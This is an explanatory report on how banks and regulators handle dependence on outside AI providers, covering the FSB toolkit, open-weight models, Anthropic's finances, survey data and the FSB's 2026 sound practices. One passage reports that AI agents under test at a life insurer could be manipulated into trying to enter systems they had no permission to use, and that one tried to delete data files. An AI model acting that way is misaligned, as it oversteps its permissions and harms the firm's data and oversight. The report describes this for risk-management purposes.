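Outages and shared errors also need different remedies. A back-up model on another cloud protects a bank from an outage, but it may repeat the first model's mistake, since most language models share a basic design and many are trained partly on the same web pages. If the forty banks each ran their own copy of one model on their own machines, no single outage could stop them all, but they would still share its errors.

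### A downloaded model as a hard case

An open-weight model is one whose learned parameters anyone can download, so a firm can run its own copy. The toolkit does not make clear whether the model's developer would become a third-party service provider if the large bank dropped its vendor and ran such a model, taken from a public repository, on its own machines.

The FSB's requirement of a "formal arrangement" suggests that the developer is not a third-party provider. The bank may have accepted a licence, but the developer has not agreed to provide any continuing service and may not know that the bank uses its model. The developer is not an nth party either, because there is no third-party provider whose supply chain it could belong to.

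The toolkit's example of machine-learning libraries suggests that third-party risk can arise without a formal contract, because engineers can download many of these libraries free of charge. The Financial Stability Board went further in its 2025 report, where it said that pre-trained models "often do not involve formal contractual relationships" but still introduce third-party risk. It did not amend the toolkit's definition to reflect this.

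The narrow reading works fairly well for interruptions, because the developer cannot switch off a copy that the bank already holds, and the model would keep running if the developer went bankrupt. It works badly for defects, because the bank relies on a model it did not build and may be unable to inspect fully, and nobody is obliged to warn it of a flaw or repair one. The FSB makes the same point about open-source software libraries, where institutions have little recourse if they find a serious bug.

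Many of the toolkit's tools are no use for a downloaded model, because there is no supplier that the bank can audit or that will report incidents or help with an exit. The bank can still test the model, record it in its register and keep another way of reviewing alerts. Recording it is worthwhile even if the definition does not strictly require it, because if forty banks download the same model and none records it, an authority that pools their registers will not see that they share it.

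Whether the toolkit covers a given model also depends on how the bank obtains and runs it. If the bank rents cloud machines to run the model, the cloud company is a third-party provider, and an outage can again stop the tool. If the bank pays a company to host the model and answer queries, the host is the third party, and the developer arguably becomes part of the host's supply chain.

### The supply chain in late 2026

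The 2025 report describes three changes since 2024, two of which could reduce concentration. New open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1 offered strong performance at lower cost, and the chip market showed "early but still modest" signs of more competition. The third, further vertical integration, could increase concentration. Cloud companies were moving into chips and data, securing their own energy supplies, and offering models designed for their own infrastructure. The Financial Stability Board warned that such bundles could work well for customers but make it harder for them to leave the provider.

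The FSB's evidence on open-weight models dates from July 2025, when they accounted for six of the top 25 language models on one public leaderboard but were less widely used than closed models. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the strongest closed ones. That gap may matter little for reading sanctions alerts, so an open-weight model could be a reasonable fallback for routine work if the bank has the machines and staff to run it. It is a weaker substitute for tasks that need the most capable models. The FSB also expected AI agents, which carry out long tasks with limited supervision, to increase firms' reliance on the agents' developers because agents connect to more of a firm's other software.

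Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, provided more recent evidence about the other layers when it published third-quarter results on 2 November 2026 in an amended prospectus for its planned share listing. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts had taken about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth since the previous quarter. She suggested that competitors' lower prices might be the reason. This fits the FSB's 2024 view of model training as the most competitive part of the chain.

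The supply of computing power looks tighter. Anthropic said that capacity bought under short-term commitments cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals. That would be consistent with a shortage, and with the inference that scarce chips raise costs before they interrupt services. However, the price of rented capacity also covers electricity and buildings, so it is weak evidence about competition among chipmakers.

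Anthropic is also building up its own dedicated infrastructure, which it calls Anthropic Direct. The FSB had mainly described cloud companies expanding into models and chips, rather than model developers expanding into infrastructure. A model that ran entirely on its developer's own infrastructure would make a better back-up for one on a public cloud, because the two would share less. But a bank that relied on that model alone would depend on one company for both the model and the infrastructure.

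### Applying the toolkit's financial test to an AI developer

The FSB suggests that financial firms check a provider's finances before signing a contract and monitor them while it lasts. It also lists financial weakness as a possible reason for leaving the provider. Outsiders have little financial information about most AI developers, so Anthropic's filing offers a rare chance to apply these checks.

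Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. According to Nolan, it made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter, which it blamed mainly on the expensive short-term computing. It also cited $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. The operating result and available cash are more useful than the net loss to a customer worried about whether the service will continue.

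On 30 September Anthropic had $146.6 billion in liquidity, including cash, short-term investments and an available credit line. It had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion of this falls due within 12 months, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The liquidity would cover those payments twice, before counting any revenue, so the company looks unlikely to fail suddenly for lack of cash in the next year.

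The longer term is much less certain. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic will probably need much more growth, or new financing, to meet them. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Growth is still fast but slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The severity of the risk depends on when the payments fall due and whether Anthropic could cancel, postpone or resell some of the capacity.

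An AI developer's financial strain could affect a bank long before the developer went bankrupt. A developer short of money might raise prices, retire older models sooner or limit how much customers can use. If it stopped paying for computing power, its suppliers might cut it off, and its service could stop quickly. A bank that plans to use a closed model for several years would therefore want to know whether the developer is profitable now and how much of its spending is fixed. The bank could also decide in advance to review its exit plan if, for example, the developer's liquidity fell sharply relative to the payments due in the coming year.

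## What has been measured, and what authorities have done since

The most detailed public figures on financial firms' use of outside AI come from a 2024 British survey. A new edition opened in 2026. It is voluntary, covers AI agents as well as earlier kinds of AI, and should produce results by the end of the year, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, a note by the law firm Burges Salmon.

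In April 2026 the Bank of England published results from a different survey, about risks to the financial system in general. Davidson (2026), in *BoE Finds More Finance Firms Challenged By AI*, reported a significant rise in the view that AI is the most challenging risk to manage. The survey measures opinion, and firms may have been thinking of hackers or faulty models rather than suppliers, so the 2024 figures remain the better evidence on suppliers.

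### What British firms reported

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run the AI survey every two years. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of firms reported using AI, up from 58% in 2022. The result depends heavily on which firms answer. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a separate government survey from early 2025, in which only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. The government links the gap to firm size, since large firms across the economy adopt AI at more than twice the rate of small ones. The inclusion of real estate firms may also explain some of the gap.

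The joint survey counts use cases, which are separate applications of AI such as detecting card fraud. Third parties implemented 33% of them in 2024, up from 17% in 2022, according to the Financial Stability Board's 2025 report on monitoring AI. The number of third-party implementations may have grown faster than their share. At those percentages, a firm with 10 AI uses in 2022 and 20 in 2024 would have gone from about two third-party implementations to about seven.

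Firms rated about 16% of third-party uses as highly material, which amounts to only about 5% of all AI uses. Foundation models made up 17% of uses, and firms rated about 12% of those as highly material. These figures fit the Financial Stability Board's view that institutions were adopting generative AI cautiously, with little use so far in critical operations. But the percentages don't reflect the scale of each use, since a fraud filter that checks every card payment at a large bank counts the same as a tool that summarises meetings for a single team.

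### Why a share of named providers is not a share of dependence

The Bank and the FCA also asked each firm for its top three providers of cloud services, models and data. The three leading model providers made up 44% of those named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. CMS's *BoE/FCA*, another law firm's summary, gives equivalent 2024 figures of 73% for cloud and 33% for data. The Financial Stability Board describes the cloud figure as about three-quarters of "cloud usage", whereas CMS describes it as a share of reported providers. The CMS version is a much weaker claim, because naming a provider does not show how much a firm buys from it or what the firm uses the service for.

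Suppose ten banks each name two model developers, giving 20 answers. Eight banks name developer A, whose model helps staff draft emails, and each pays it £100,000 a year. The two largest banks name developer B, whose model decides which held payments to release, and each pays it £5 million. The other ten answers are small developers that earn £1.2 million in total.

| | Share of answers | Share of spending | Critical operations that rely on it |
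|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 40% | 7% | None |
| Developer B | 10% | 83% | Payments at the two largest banks |
| All others | 50% | 10% | None |

A looks four times as important as B in the first column. Ranking them by spending works better here, but only because B is expensive. If B charged each bank £50,000, its share of spending would fall to about 5%, but its failure would still stop the same payments.

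The question also limits how many suppliers a firm can name. A firm with thirty suppliers can name no more than a firm with three, so the answers may leave out many small suppliers and overstate the largest suppliers' share.

The rise from 18% to 44% shows that firms came to share more suppliers, but these two figures are a poor basis for estimating the one for 2026. The Bank and the FCA published the earlier results in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and much of the increase may come from firms buying a new kind of model from the few companies that sold it.

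### What authorities ask, and how often

Surveys in other countries give less detail about which suppliers firms share. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, found in 2022 and 2024 that most firms used external AI providers, even if they also built some applications themselves. It also found that many smaller institutions relied on providers entirely. In its 2024 survey, over 90% of the respondents that used AI used generative chatbots from AI companies. Japan's Financial Services Agency found in 2024 that many firms bought AI from vendors. Some Japanese firms chose open-source software to limit their reliance on particular providers.

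The Financial Stability Board asked its members in early 2025 how they monitor AI. It received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on AI adoption, mostly through surveys of financial institutions. Fewer than half collected it every year, and none did so more often.

Many authorities asked about third-party AI, typically how many applications a firm used and how many of those came from outside developers. Only a few asked how critical the applications were. Several judged concentration by which providers firms used most often, a method with the same weakness as the British provider figures. The FSB found "not much evidence" that authorities were studying substitutability in depth.

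One reason is that criticality is hard to establish with a questionnaire. An authority has to understand how a model fits into a firm's operations, which often requires follow-up interviews. Authorities also want to keep their surveys short. One authority credited its simple questions for the very high response rate to its voluntary survey. A short survey can establish how many firms use a model, but probably not what would happen to each firm without it.

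Survey answers are harder to add up because firms classify AI models inconsistently. Some firms that adapt an outside developer's model report it as third-party, while others report it as internally developed. If 60 banks had adapted the same model and half of them reported it as internally developed, a survey would count 30 dependent banks instead of 60.

AI providers could clear up some of this uncertainty, but the surveys generally do not include them, and many are outside the reach of financial supervision. Authorities collect reports of operational incidents, but these cover every kind of technology, and it can be hard to pick out the ones that involve AI. The authorities the FSB interviewed nevertheless preferred to keep their rules technology-neutral unless separate rules for AI became necessary.

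### The 2025 indicators

To help fill these gaps, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) suggested indicators under five headings, based on the toolkit's criteria for systemic dependencies. The table gives one indicator from each heading. The last column describes each indicator's weakness, an assessment that is not the FSB's.

| Heading | Example of an indicator | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
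| Third-party relationships | Share of AI applications that third parties implement | The importance of each application, and AI hidden inside ordinary software |
| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services and their providers | Services that have become critical since a firm last assessed them |
| Concentration | Number of critical AI services that depend on one provider or closely connected providers | Unrelated providers that run on the same cloud |
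| Substitutability | Estimated cost and time of switching | The delay if many firms switch at once |
| Systemic importance of firms | Share of the sector's assets held by firms whose critical operations use third-party AI | Firms with few assets that process many payments |

Other indicators on the FSB's list address some of these weaknesses. Authorities could ask what share of all third-party business software relies on AI, which would capture models inside software that firms had not bought as AI. They could also collect what institutions learn about their providers' own suppliers, to identify providers that rely on the same cloud.

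The FSB also suggests comparing the price and performance of widely used models, partly by using public leaderboards. This comparison is easy and quick to update, but it gives little indication of how long an individual bank would need to change models.

More indicators would not be enough if an authority collected each as a separate total. Suppose it learns that 40 banks use AI in critical operations and that 40 buy from the same developer. These might be the same 40 banks, using the developer's model for payments, or many of the developer's customers might use it only to draft emails. To tell the difference, the authority needs to know the provider, the operation and the switching time for each service at each bank. A register could record all three together, though firms would pay more to maintain it than to answer a short survey.

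Where direct data are missing, the FSB suggests proxies such as patents, job advertisements and company filings. The largest US banks filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications in ten years. Patents show an interest in AI, but they don't show whether a bank depends on outside providers, because a bank can patent its own method and still run it on another company's model.

Outages provide more direct evidence. The Financial Stability Board cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that compares ChatGPT outages with trading activity. They found that outages had robust associations with trading volume, the variance of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough investors were using ChatGPT for its absence to affect markets. The comparison does not identify those investors or show that any institution's critical operations stopped. An authority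 with records of both outages and operations could try a similar comparison with payment delays or loan approvals.

### Twelve sound practices

In 2026 the FSB moved from measuring AI use to advising firms on it. It published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) for consultation on 10 June and the final report on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the 12 practices, of which four cover governing AI across an organisation and eight cover managing it from risk assessment through to use.

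Under the last of the twelve practices, institutions should manage their dependence on external AI providers with attention to performance, transparency, data quality, concentration in the supply chain and business continuity. The June draft covered the same five subjects, according to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*. DIGIT reports that the FSB added material on third-party risk, AI agents, documentation and transparency after the consultation.

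The 2023 toolkit already covered continuity and supply chains. The attention to transparency and data quality reflects a problem that is worse with AI, because a bank may be unable to find out what data a supplier used to train its model. AI agents create another problem. During testing, a large life insurer found that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. A plan for outages would not help in a case like that, because the supplier's service could be running normally, and the insurer would need to limit what the agent can access.

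The practices are advice and create no new legal duties. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not intend them as an international standard, though it "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to them. Skadden nevertheless expects them to influence supervisors, and in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) it recommends that institutions compare their own governance with them and keep a central inventory of their AI. A supervisor could not penalise a bank merely for departing from the FSB's text, but could ask why it had no inventory. If many banks kept one, authorities would have a better source for the 2025 indicators than occasional surveys.

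### Frontier AI and shared suppliers

Orrick reports that some of the FSB's practices would help with the risks of frontier AI (the most capable models), although the FSB did not design them for that purpose. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and is Governor of the Bank of England, warned governments about those risks in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, dated 28 August 2026. The FSB summarised his most immediate concern as the models' effect on cyber risk. He wrote that they could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber attacks and undermine confidence in markets, especially because of "highly concentrated third-party service providers" (Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*).

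Banks face this danger whether or not they use AI. If attackers used a model to find a flaw in payment software that fifty banks run, they could attack all fifty before the vendor repaired it. The vendor could use a similar model to find the flaw first, but it would then have to distribute the repair quickly, and a faulty update to widely used software can itself cause widespread outages, as the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 showed.

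Bailey asked governments to support the safe release and deployment of models. He asked financial firms to make sure they could recover from attacks and that their critical technology providers were resilient. According to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026), firms and providers should also prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". The toolkit's sector-wide exercises are one way to rehearse for this.

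The letter is a request, so authorities would have to use their own powers to enforce any of it. Bailey wrote to the G20 again in October to introduce the finished practices and other reports. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that the safe adoption of AI will stay on the FSB's agenda in 2027.

### How strictly to supervise AI use

Michelle Bowman, now the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in a November 2024 speech, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, that regulators should concentrate on the risks of particular uses of AI rather than on the technology. She said an overly cautious approach could push activity out of regulated banks or stop them from using AI at all. On this reasoning, a tool that summarises documents should face lighter oversight than one that approves loans.

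Bowman also chairs the FSB committee to which the industry sent its comments on the sound practices. The trade association GFMA (2026) asked the FSB to keep the practices proportionate and not to let them become prescriptive rules. The final text allows simpler safeguards at smaller institutions and for lower-risk applications, and more extensive ones where AI supports critical functions.

British members of parliament pressed for more action. The House of Commons Treasury Committee examined whether regulators were doing enough about AI in finance, and reported in January 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026)). It described the Bank of England's approach as "wait and see". Breeden, a deputy governor, rejected that description on the Bank's behalf in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).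 The Bank has pointed to its surveys and to the AI Consortium, a group of public and private bodies that it set up with the FCA in May 2025 and that studies concentration among model providers, among other subjects. This is evidence that the Bank is studying the problem, but it only partly answers critics who want the Bank to act.

The British survey gives Bowman's argument some support. Firms did not consider about 84% of their third-party AI uses highly material, and requiring a full exit plan for each of those would take staff away from more important uses. But each firm rates only the risk to itself, so forty banks could each reasonably call a shared coding assistant low-risk even though its errors could reach all of them. An authority could let the banks skip the exit plan and the detailed audit but still require them to record the tool and its developer.
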